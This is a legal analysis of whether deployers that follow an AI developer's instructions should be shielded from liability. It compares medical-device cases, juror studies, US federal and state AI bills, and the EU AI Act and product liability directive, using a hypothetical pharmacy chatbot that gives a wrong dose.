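| Claim | What the jury found | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Family against hospital | The hospital was negligent, and its negligence helped cause the infection | $1 million |
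| Family against Olympus, over the design | The design was reasonably safe | None |
| Family against Olympus, over warnings and instructions | They were inadequate, but this did not cause Bigler's death | None |
| Hospital against Olympus, over warnings and instructions | They were inadequate, and this harmed the hospital | $6.6 million, down from $25.4 million |

The jury reduced the hospital's award because the hospital had been negligent and had failed to limit 57 percent of its losses. Neither account of the verdict explains what the hospital did wrong, leaving it unclear whether it departed from the instructions or followed them when a careful hospital would have done more.

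Under a full safe harbor, the family's recovery would have depended on what the hospital did wrong. If the hospital had skipped a cleaning step, it would have lost its protection and the family would still have collected $1 million. If it had followed every step but was at fault for something else, such as continuing to rely on the instructions after its own complaint about debris, the family would have received nothing, because the safe harbor would have blocked the claim against the hospital and the jury had rejected the claims against Olympus.

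The hospital, by contrast, won money from the company that had written the inadequate instructions. Like Spearin in the dry dock case, it had a claim against the party whose instructions it followed, but it was still liable to the person who was hurt.

In January 2018 Judge Steve Rosen ordered a new trial because Olympus had not properly disclosed the 2008 emails about the brush. It had handed them over in Japanese, among thousands of pages, without the translation the rules required. He ordered Olympus to pay the family $250,000 as a sanction and to cover the family's legal expenses for the new trial. He also found that the hospital had wrongly failed to give Olympus a spreadsheet of scope test results. Mealey's (2018) describes the new trial as covering consumer-law violations and punitive damages, and the sanctions as additional to the $1 million verdict.

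On December 10, 2018, Olympus announced settlements with Theresa Bigler and another widow for undisclosed amounts, according to Drugwatch's *‘Superbug’ Outbreaks Lead to $85M in Fines, Possible Prison Time* (2018). No second jury heard the emails. The company also pleaded guilty that day to federal charges of failing to file required reports about infections in Europe. It paid an $80 million fine and forfeited another $5 million.

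### When the instructions are the problem

The FDA had meanwhile ordered Olympus and its two competitors to test how well their cleaning instructions worked in real hospitals. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, announced early results on the day of the guilty plea. In *Statement from Jeff Shuren, M.D., J.D., Director of the Center for Devices*, he called following the manufacturer's instructions critical but "not sufficient to avoid all infections". In the final results, 35 of 859 samples taken from the TJF-Q180V after cleaning, or 4.1 percent, tested positive for bacteria more often associated with disease.

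A second set of studies tested whether hospital staff could follow the instructions. The FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022) reports that staff often had difficulty understanding and following them, so they could not clean the scopes successfully. The companies also traced contamination to damaged scopes and to bacteria picked up in handling and storage, so the 4.1 percent does not measure what perfect compliance would have achieved.

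Bad instructions can therefore defeat a safe harbor in two ways. A hospital loses its protection when its staff can't follow a confusing manual, even though the mistake is largely the manufacturer's. If the manual is clear but inadequate, a hospital that follows it keeps its protection, and the infected patient has to seek compensation from someone else. To avoid the first result, a legislature could require developers to test their guides on the kind of staff who will use them. This seems to work for scopes. Manufacturers used the studies to rewrite the instructions for newer models, and users had a high success rate in later tests.

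Virginia Mason's officials said they had stopped the outbreak with an expensive "test-and-hold" protocol, in which staff tested scopes for bacteria and held them before reuse. The FDA later encouraged hospitals to consider doing their own sampling. Similarly, a pharmacy chain could have a pharmacist check a daily sample of the assistant's answers about doses, and stop the assistant from answering such questions if errors appeared. The hospital and the pharmacy chain can both check results without understanding why the product fails. A shield that depended only on following the written instructions would give a deployer no extra protection for adding such a check.

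### Warning the hospital as well as the surgeon

Olympus had sent its instructions to the hospital, whose staff did the cleaning. With other devices, the hospital buys the product and a doctor who works or has privileges there operates it, and the manufacturer may have warned only one of them. In *Taylor*, Harrison Medical Center in Washington State had bought a surgical robot called da Vinci from Intuitive Surgical.

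Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It told them not to use its surgical robot for prostate surgery on patients who were obese or had previous lower abdominal surgery. It also told them to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Dr. Scott Bildsten chose Fred Taylor for his first unsupervised robotic operation. Taylor had a body mass index of 39, above Intuitive's recommended limit of 30, and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, then kidney and lung failure, and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later.

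Taylor's side settled with the doctors and the hospital and went to trial against Intuitive alone. The jury found that the company had adequately warned Bildsten. The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The court reasoned that a manufacturer can rely on the surgeon to warn the patient but must warn the hospital itself, because the hospital needs the warnings to decide who may operate with the robot. It compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the airplane's manual as much as its pilots do.

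The facts also show why a manufacturer's minimum is a weak measure of care. Intuitive required two supervised operations before a surgeon worked alone, and Harrison required no more. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons did not become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 procedures. Intuitive's lawyer acknowledged that Harrison had an independent duty, which it could not delegate, to judge whether Bildsten was competent to operate unsupervised. A safe harbor for following Intuitive's training rules would have greatly weakened that duty.

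Defense lawyers disliked the decision. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called it a significant and unwarranted expansion of the law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expected few other states to follow it. The decision's practical point still applies to AI, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic model decides which doctors use it, on which patients and with what training. A developer that puts its warnings only on the doctor's screen has not warned the people who make those decisions.

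### Labels for medical AI

The FDA generally regulates software that analyzes medical scans, including AI, as a device, so the developer has to supply instructions for use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that the labeling of AI devices also disclose that the product uses AI, what the model takes in and produces, how well it performed and what its known limits are, and it included a sample model card. Guidance does not bind companies, but those that want the FDA's permission to sell a device have good reason to follow it.

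In 2016 Congress removed some other software from the FDA's authority over medical devices. A program that recommends a treatment to a clinician is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Congress was relying on the clinician to catch mistakes, much as courts do under the learned intermediary doctrine.

In December 2023, the federal health department issued a rule, known as HTI-1, on predictive models inside electronic health records. It requires companies that want federal certification for their record software to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply, including its intended use, the uses to avoid, the training data and the test results. The department chose to require disclosure instead of reviewing the quality of the models itself. In December 2025,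 it proposed dropping these model-card requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. Without them, a hospital would depend on its contract to obtain the documents it would have to follow to qualify for a safe harbor.

### How jurors judge a doctor who uses AI

Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how a jury might treat such a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories to read. In each, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they showed no similar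 leniency toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient, compared with about 73 percent when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were about 64 and 79 percent.

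In both experiments, doctors could look better for agreeing with the AI and worse for overruling it. The participants did not hear experts or deliberate together, as real jurors do. More important for a safe harbor, neither experiment varied whether the doctor had used the system as its developer directed. Agreeing with an AI's output is different from following its instructions for use, and a doctor can do either without the other. For example, a doctor who accepts every recommendation from a model designed for adults while treating a child has agreed with the AI but ignored its intended use.

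The RISE Act would do little for these doctors, because its immunity covers only the developer and they would still be liable for malpractice.

### What the FDA adds

The oversight behind a medical label has gaps. The Bigler family alleged that Olympus had not obtained FDA clearance for the redesigned scope before selling it, and the agency cleared the device only in 2016, after Olympus had modified it. The problems with the cleaning instructions eventually came to light largely through the FDA's authority over products already in use. Manufacturers have to report serious injuries, prosecutors can charge a company that doesn't, and the agency can order studies of whether the instructions work.

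Most model specifications and deployment guides have no equivalent. The developer of a general-purpose model has no general federal duty to report that the model gave a customer a dangerous dose. The pharmacy chain could report the error to the developer, as Virginia Mason reported the debris in 2011, but the developer would be free to leave the guide unchanged and not tell the other pharmacies.

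## Which American laws and bills tie AI liability to the developer's documents?

No AI statute enacted by California, Colorado or Texas allows a deployer to defeat an injury claim by showing that it followed the developer's documents. Two bills in Congress would tie liability more closely to those documents. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer's statement of intended use would help determine whether a deployer could be dismissed from a lawsuit. Under the RISE Act, the developer, rather than the deployer, could be dismissed if it had published its documents.

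Neither bill has got far. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the AI LEAD Act's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, the day Durbin and Hawley introduced it. The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI bills, updated on August 3, lists only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Neither Durbin nor Lummis ran for another term, so reviving the AI LEAD Act would depend on Hawley, and the RISE Act would need a new sponsor.

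### The AI LEAD Act: dismissing the deployer

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim, alongside existing state law, for harm caused by an AI system. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. In a design claim, the customer in the pharmacy case might not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. A jury could infer a defect if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from one and other causes did not account for the whole accident. (The bill also requires design claimants to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, and it does not explain how the two rules fit together.)

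A deployer would be in a much better position. Under section 102(a), it would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system contrary to its intended use. Under section 102(b), a use the developer intended would not count as substantial modification or intentional misuse. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court would infer one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product.

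The developer's documents also help determine what counts as a "substantial modification." A change qualifies only if the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it, and it alters the system's purpose, use, function or design. The pharmacy chain added its own instructions and drug leaflets to a general-purpose model, and the customer's lawyer might call that a change of function. But the developer had told health businesses in its guide to connect the model to approved drug information, so it had authorized the leaflets. Without that line in the guide, the argument would depend on what the developer should have anticipated.

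A change that only reduces a risk doesn't count as a substantial modification either. The chain could therefore have a pharmacist check the assistant's answers, or block questions about doses, without weakening its position.

If the chain has neither modified nor misused the system, Section 302(b) requires the court to grant the chain's request to be dismissed, as long as the developer is a party within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment.

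If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, section 302(a) allows the court to hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer can then seek indemnity from the developer, including for legal costs, but a claim against an insolvent company may be worth very little. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a U.S. agent to receive legal papers before they offer a system in the country, which should make it somewhat easier to bring them to court.

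This bill is the closest American legislation to the proposed shield. The developer's statements about intended use affect whether the deployer has to defend the case at all, and the customer still has a defendant who can pay. But the bill differs from the proposal in some important ways.

A deployer can be entitled to dismissal without following the developer's instructions. Suppose the chain had used the assistant for exactly what the developer intended but had never kept logs or offered customers a human pharmacist, as the guide required. That looks careless, but it probably isn't a substantial modification or an intentional misuse, so the chain would still be entitled to dismissal. The test resembles the second, weaker meaning of compliance, which only requires the deployer to stay within what the developer permits. A developer could tighten the test by writing its precautions into the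 intended use, for example by offering the model for medication questions "only where a pharmacist reviews each answer".

Even then, the misuse has to be intentional, and the bill doesn't make clear what the deployer must intend. A chain that read the restriction and ignored it would clearly meet this requirement. One that never opened the document could argue that it meant to use the system but not to misuse it. If courts accepted that argument, the bill would treat deployers who hadn't read the documents better than those who had.

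The bill is also best read as leaving ordinary negligence claims standing. The dismissal rule covers a "liability action", which the bill defines as a civil action under its own section 301. The bill displaces state law only where the two conflict, and it allows states to give people stronger protection. The customer could therefore lose her federal claim against the chain and carry on with a state claim that a careful pharmacy would have had someone check the answers. The chain would reply that the definition covers actions "based on any theory" and that Congress can't have meant to dismiss deployers from one suit and leave them open to another, but section 301 only authorizes suits for violations of the bill's own provisions. Because negligence is the natural claim against a deployer, the rule protects deployers much less than it first appears to.

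A business that builds its own assistant may also count as a developer under the bill, which defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. An AI system can be an application that uses machine learning. The chain did not train the model, but it arguably designed and produced the assistant. If a court treated the assistant as a separate product, it could hold the chain liable as its developer, and the special rule for deployers would then give the chain little help. A pharmacy that bought a finished assistant from a vendor would be much safer. Many businesses do what the chain did, and the bill gives no clear point at which configuring a model becomes producing an application.

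### An older version of the same rule

The AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule adapts an idea that many states already apply to shops. Innocent seller statutes release a business that merely sold a defective product, so the injured person has to pursue the manufacturer. Texas has had one since 2003. Under its statute, a seller that did not make the product is generally not liable for harm the product causes. But the seller stays liable if, for example, it took part in the design, altered the product in a way that caused the harm, or actually knew of the defect when it supplied the product. It also stays liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

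The pharmacy chain might try to use such a statute today, but it would first have to persuade a court that the assistant on its website is a product and that the chain is its seller. The exception for design might also apply, because the chain configured the assistant itself.

The AI LEAD Act has no exception for known defects. If staff had discussed earlier wrong doses by email, a Texas court could keep the chain in the case for knowing about the defect. Under section 302(b) of the Act, the emails would be irrelevant unless they showed modification or intentional misuse. The contract-specification defense for builders also fails when the danger was plain, so the Act is more lenient on this point than two bodies of law it resembles.

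### Colorado: a co-defendant and no defense

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and replaces an AI act the state passed in 2024. It covers systems that process personal data and materially influence decisions about people's access to jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Its liability section, 6-1-1707, applies only to suits for unlawful discrimination, so a hiring case is a good example of how it works.

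Suppose the chain licenses a tool that ranks applicants for counter jobs, and the tool unlawfully marks down older people. The developer must give the chain a statement covering the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limits and risks, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. The developer must also notify the chain of material updates within a reasonable time, and tell the chain when it is withholding information the chain needs for its own disclosures to consumers.

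If the chain uses the tool to rank applicants, as the developer documented, both companies can be liable to a rejected applicant, and the court assigns each its share of the fault. If the chain uses the tool to choose which pharmacists to dismiss, and the developer never intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for that use, the developer is not liable under the section, and only the chain is responsible for the decision.

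In Colorado, a deployer that follows the developer's documents can therefore share liability with the developer. The deployer's share of the fault may be smaller, especially if the documents concealed a problem, but it remains liable for its own acts and omissions. Under the act, neither compliance with the act itself nor the involvement of an automated system in the decision is a defense to a violation of other law.

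The main rule, section 6-1-1707(5)(b), protects a developer from liability for uses it did not intend or document, even if it gave the deployer no documents. A condition that the developer supply documents appears in two other places.

The first concerns contracts. The act voids terms that require one company to cover liability for another's discriminatory acts or omissions. A developer can keep such a term for a use it did not intend or document, but only if it met its duty to supply documentation. A developer that supplied none could still escape liability to the employee, but it would have to pay for its own share of any fault without help from the deployer.

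The second, in section 6-1-1707(6), is harder to interpret. It preserves the deployer's liability for its independent acts, including an undocumented use "if" the developer supplied the required documentation. A chain that received no documents might argue that the legislature meant to spare it. The argument seems weak, because this subsection only governs how courts read the rest of the section, which doesn't remove the deployer's liability. If a court accepted it, an employee dismissed through an undocumented use could have nobody to sue, since subsection (5)(b) would protect the developer.

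Documents can also help exempt a system from most of the act. A chatbot that gives people information or recommendations is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for any of the listed decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can meet the second condition with a sentence in its usage policy.

The 2024 act was more favorable to deployers. It required them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In a suit by the attorney general, the court had to presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if the deployer had complied with the act's requirements, which included a risk-management program, impact assessments and notices to consumers. The attorney general could rebut the presumption. Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a similar presumption in 2025, but the governor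 vetoed it.

That presumption required compliance with a statute, and following a vendor's guide was not enough. Another part of Colorado's 2024 act came closer to the proposed bargain. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk-management program and its own impact assessments if, among other conditions, it used the system for the purposes the developer had disclosed and didn't train it on its own data. Small businesses could in effect rely on the developer's work, but the exemption covered only regulatory duties and gave them no immunity from lawsuits. The new act has neither the presumption nor this exemption.

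### The RISE Act: protecting the author instead

Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect the company that writes the documents from liability, but not the doctor, lawyer or other "learned professional" who uses its product for a client. The bill describes these professionals as exercising independent judgment when they use tools, so they could hardly argue that the developer's instructions left them no room for judgment.

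To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish its model card and specification before deployment. Its documentation for professionals must cover known limits, failure modes and suitable fields of use. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers, so the standard would fall if the whole industry published less.

The bill's definition of a model specification covers text or configuration instructions, supplied by a developer, that set the product's "intended base behavior, tone, constraints, or goals" and materially influence its outputs across users or sessions. It includes hidden prompts, guidance for human raters, and any constitution or similar document that the developer used in training, even where one AI system trained another. (Anthropic calls its guiding document for Claude a constitution.) The definition is much broader than the set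 of documents a deployer would follow, because its purpose is to show professionals what shaped the product.

The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and must publish a written justification with each redaction. A company could probably redact an instruction that revealed its pricing methods, but it couldn't redact one that told the model to sound confident about doses when the evidence was weak.

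The developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Suppose it learns on March 1 that the model gives wrong totals when two medicines contain the same drug. It has until March 31 to add this to its documents. If a pharmacist asks the model about a dose on March 20 and passes on a wrong answer, the developer can still claim immunity. If the same thing happens on April 5, the developer loses its immunity if it has not updated the documents and the missing update was a proximate cause of the harm. The pharmacist would be open to a malpractice claim on either date.

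Recklessness could defeat the immunity even within the 30 days. A developer that knew patients were likely to be poisoned that week and said nothing would have trouble arguing that the bill gave it a month. For less serious problems, though, the bill allows a period in which the developer knows of a danger, the professional doesn't, and only the professional can be liable.

The original pharmacy case falls outside the immunity because the customer asked the assistant herself and no professional was involved. In the version with the pharmacist, the chain might claim the developer's protection, because the bill treats anyone who offers an AI product under their own name or brand as a developer, even if someone else built the underlying technology. To qualify, the chain would have to publish a specification for the product, which might include training guidance that only the model's maker has.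 Employers are ordinarily liable for their employees' carelessness, so the chain would probably still have to pay for its pharmacist's carelessness even if it were immune for the product's errors.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute offers state legislatures a template product liability bill, which has no legal force unless a state adopts it. The bill would treat the developer of a powerful general-purpose model as a product manufacturer. The developer could avoid that status only by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm.

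The bill lists what does not count as a substantial alteration, including routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering, connecting the model to outside documents, and deployment within the parameters contemplated by the developer's documentation. This list clearly covers the pharmacy chain's use of drug leaflets and instructions, as well as anything else the chain did in following the developer's guide. Following the documents therefore helps keep the developer liable, as it does in Colorado.

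It doesn't release the chain. If a court finds the model defective, each developer, distributor and deployer whose acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable, so the customer can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The bill does not require those acts to be careless, and putting the assistant on its website may be enough to make the chain liable. The chain could then seek contribution from the developer, and the court would consider how much each company knew about the model's behavior and risks. That should favor a pharmacy that had seen only the guide over a developer that had seen the test results.

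Under the bill, compliance with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". The bill does not mention compliance with a developer's own guide, but it would be odd for a court to give such a guide more weight than an industry standard.

A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead exempt deployers from liability for catastrophic harm caused by a model, whether or not they had followed any instructions. Developers would be strictly liable for that harm, without proof of a defect. One customer's liver injury is unlikely to count as a catastrophe, so the organization's proposals would release the pharmacy from the largest claims but keep it liable for ordinary ones. There is a case for this difference, since a pharmacy can do something about wrong doses but has very little control over whether a model can help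 someone build a weapon.

### What California and Texas have enacted

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars both developers and deployers from using the AI's autonomy as a defense. It still allows other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The pharmacy chain could therefore use the developer's documents to show that it had no warning of the error or that the developer was more to blame. But it could not argue that, because it had followed every instruction, the model alone was responsible.

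The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 1, 2026, includes what looks more like a safe harbor. The Act prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves or intentionally and unlawfully discriminating against them. But a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, if the defendant also substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

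Deployers can use this defense too, but it wouldn't help the chain. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas act, so the defense doesn't apply to a private claim for an overdose. The chain also had no prohibited purpose. Like Ohio's data security law, the act refers to a standard from a body that doesn't sell the product. A developer's guide would matter only as part of the chain's evidence that it managed its risks properly.

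### The proposals of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the debate in Washington had turned to AI agents that break into computer systems. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build. Legal experts doubted that current law achieves this, partly because it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is liable for what an agent does. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thought that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under current law.

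The bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose deployers as well as developers to liability. When Hawley announced it, he proposed to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as imposing both civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, so it would not apply to a harm such as a wrong medication dose. In a hacking case, a deployer that had followed the developer's security instructions would have a decent argument that it wasn't reckless, and the developer's documents would be useful evidence, as they already are in negligence cases.

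Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act focuses on developers, who would be responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc explains. Trahan's announcement of October 7, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

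Making developers liable does not by itself release deployers. If the pharmacy chain's own carelessness helped to cause an injury, a stricter rule for the developer would give the injured person another defendant. She might then choose not to sue the chain, but the rule wouldn't defeat her claim against it. Wu also describes the CLAIM Act as making it easier for third parties to sue, which may matter because the customer who typed the question was a user of the system. Her father would more easily count as a third party in the version where she asked on his behalf.

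The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would subject both deployers and developers to liability and a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A pharmacy that deploys AI, for example, can foresee that customers will ask about painkillers, regardless of any instructions in the developer's guide for handling those questions.

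### The pharmacy case under each text

The table assumes that the chain followed the developer's guide in full and that the customer asked the assistant herself.

| Text | Status | What following the guide does for the chain | What the customer has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill, in committee | Helps show intended use, so the court dismisses the chain from the federal claim if the developer is in the case and can pay. The chain may lose this if it counts as the assistant's developer | Federal claim against the developer, and probably a state negligence claim against the chain |
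| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nothing, because the liability section covers only discrimination | Existing Colorado law against both |
| RISE Act | Federal bill, in committee | Nothing, because no licensed professional used the assistant | Existing law against both. If a pharmacist had relayed the answer, the developer could be immune |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Template for state legislatures | Keeps the developer liable as manufacturer and may reduce the chain's final share | If the model was defective, the full sum from the developer, or from the chain if it also caused the harm |
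| California AB 316 | In force | Provides evidence of care and of the developer's fault | Existing law against both, and neither can blame the AI's autonomy |
| Texas AI act | In force | Nothing against a private claim | Existing Texas law, which may release a mere seller |

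## What does European law do with a deployer who follows the instructions?

The EU's AI Act, a regulation on the safety of AI systems, goes further than the American bills in one respect, because it will legally require many deployers to follow the developer's instructions. But complying gives a deployer no defense against an injured person's claim. The rules on compensation come from each country's own law and from a new EU directive on product liability, which covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026.

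### A duty to follow the instructions

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for AI systems in use to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 25* and *Article 26* pages set out how the Act divides responsibility between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer.

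Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that deployers can understand. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in the provider's tests, and anything known or foreseeable that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe when the system could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. Finally, they must cover human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. According to *Recital 72*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this information should help deployers meet their own obligations.

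Under Article 26, the deployer must take appropriate measures to use the system according to those instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system as the instructions direct, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's intended purpose. A deployer that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

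A deployer's duty to follow the instructions ends when it has reason to think that doing so may create a risk. It must then promptly inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, and stop using the system. If Virginia Mason had complained about a high-risk AI system instead of a scope, it would also have had to tell the regulator, and could not have kept relying on the manual while it waited for an answer.

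The law would require deployers to follow the provider's instructions, much as users must follow a pesticide label. But for most of the purposes listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance with the AI Act, so a deployer may be legally required to follow instructions that no regulator has read.

### No defense in the Act

The AI Act does not protect deployers who follow the instructions from claims for damages. Under Article 26(3), the duties to follow instructions and assign oversight leave the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law intact, including the ordinary duty to take care.

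Under one clause in Article 26, a bank that follows the financial-services rules on internal governance automatically meets its duty to monitor a high-risk AI system. Legislators could have written a similar clause for civil liability but did not. Even the bank's clause covers only its duty to the regulator, so a customer harmed by the system could still argue that the bank monitored it badly.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

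Following the documents does help a deployer avoid becoming the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's obligations for a high-risk system if it:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk; or
3. changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

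A shop that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would fall under the third rule if the developer had never offered the chatbot for hiring. The shop would then need to test and document the system and write the instructions for use. It avoids these duties if it keeps to the purpose stated in the developer's documents.

The original developer stops being the provider of that system, but it must normally help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limits and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which leaves the shop with all the provider's duties and no right to the developer's help. One sentence in a developer's documents can also change the legal position considerably under Colorado's exemption for chatbots.

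### The new dates

The duties in Articles 13, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the Omnibus did not change the deployer's duty to follow instructions.

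Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a developer puts a hiring tool on the EU market before December 2027, neither the developer nor its customers will have these duties until the developer significantly changes the design. This exemption also covers copies the developer sells after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore be using a high-risk tool in 2031 that never came with the instructions Article 13 describes.

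The rules for medical AI may also change before they apply. The Omnibus requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and to limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas. This power covers Article 13 but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore decide that medical-device law already ensures good instructions, but hospitals would still have to follow those instructions.

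The pharmacy chain's assistant may not be high-risk. Annex III doesn't list advice about medicines, and a tool that only finds the right leaflet probably isn't a medical device. A tool that calculates a safe dose for a particular patient might be. If the assistant were a medical device, the chain would probably be its provider, because the Act gives that role to a business that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The chain would then have to write the instructions for use, and following the developer's guide would not fulfil that duty.

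### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new *Directive on liability for defective products*, replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures someone or damages a consumer's property or data, even if they were careful. Member states have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026. (Some summaries give the start date as December 10, because the original text covered products marketed "after" December 9. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* brought it forward by a day, so that products launched on December 9 itself would not fall between the old directive and the new one.)

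Under the new directive, software is a product, even when customers use it over the internet. American courts have left that question open. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, add that courts should treat AI providers as manufacturers. But the recitals also state that information itself, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. The defendant in the pharmacy case could therefore argue that a wrong dose is only wrong information. The customer has a decent reply, because the software generated the dose rather than showing her one that a person had written, and the recitals expressly recognize that software can cause damage through its execution.

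A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions for use and any use that was reasonably foreseeable. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If the model often gave wrong totals for medicines containing the same drug, a warning in the guide would not make the model safe.

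The deployer's compliance matters here mainly because it helps the injured person. Foreseeable use includes use in line with the manufacturer's information, so if the chain followed the guide, the developer could hardly argue that this use was unforeseeable. If the chain ignored part of the guide, the developer might have a better argument, but some misuse is foreseeable too. Once the customer proves that a defect helped cause her injury, the chain's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes her.

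Bad instructions can also make a claimant's case easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 13 applies, a claimant could argue that a high-risk system was defective because its instructions omitted a danger the developer knew about. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

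### A burned patient in Besançon

The directive lets an injured person sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative or, if there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product. Distributors are liable only in limited circumstances. The directive doesn't list businesses that merely use the product among those she can sue.

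In the leading case, a heated mattress with a defective temperature control burned Thomas Dutrueux, 13, during an operation at the university hospital in Besançon, France, in October 2000. French courts ordered the hospital to pay him €9,000 and his health insurance fund almost €6,000. They applied a French rule that public hospitals must compensate patients when equipment fails during treatment, whether or not the hospital was at fault. The hospital appealed, arguing that under the 1985 directive only the manufacturer was liable, since its identity was known.

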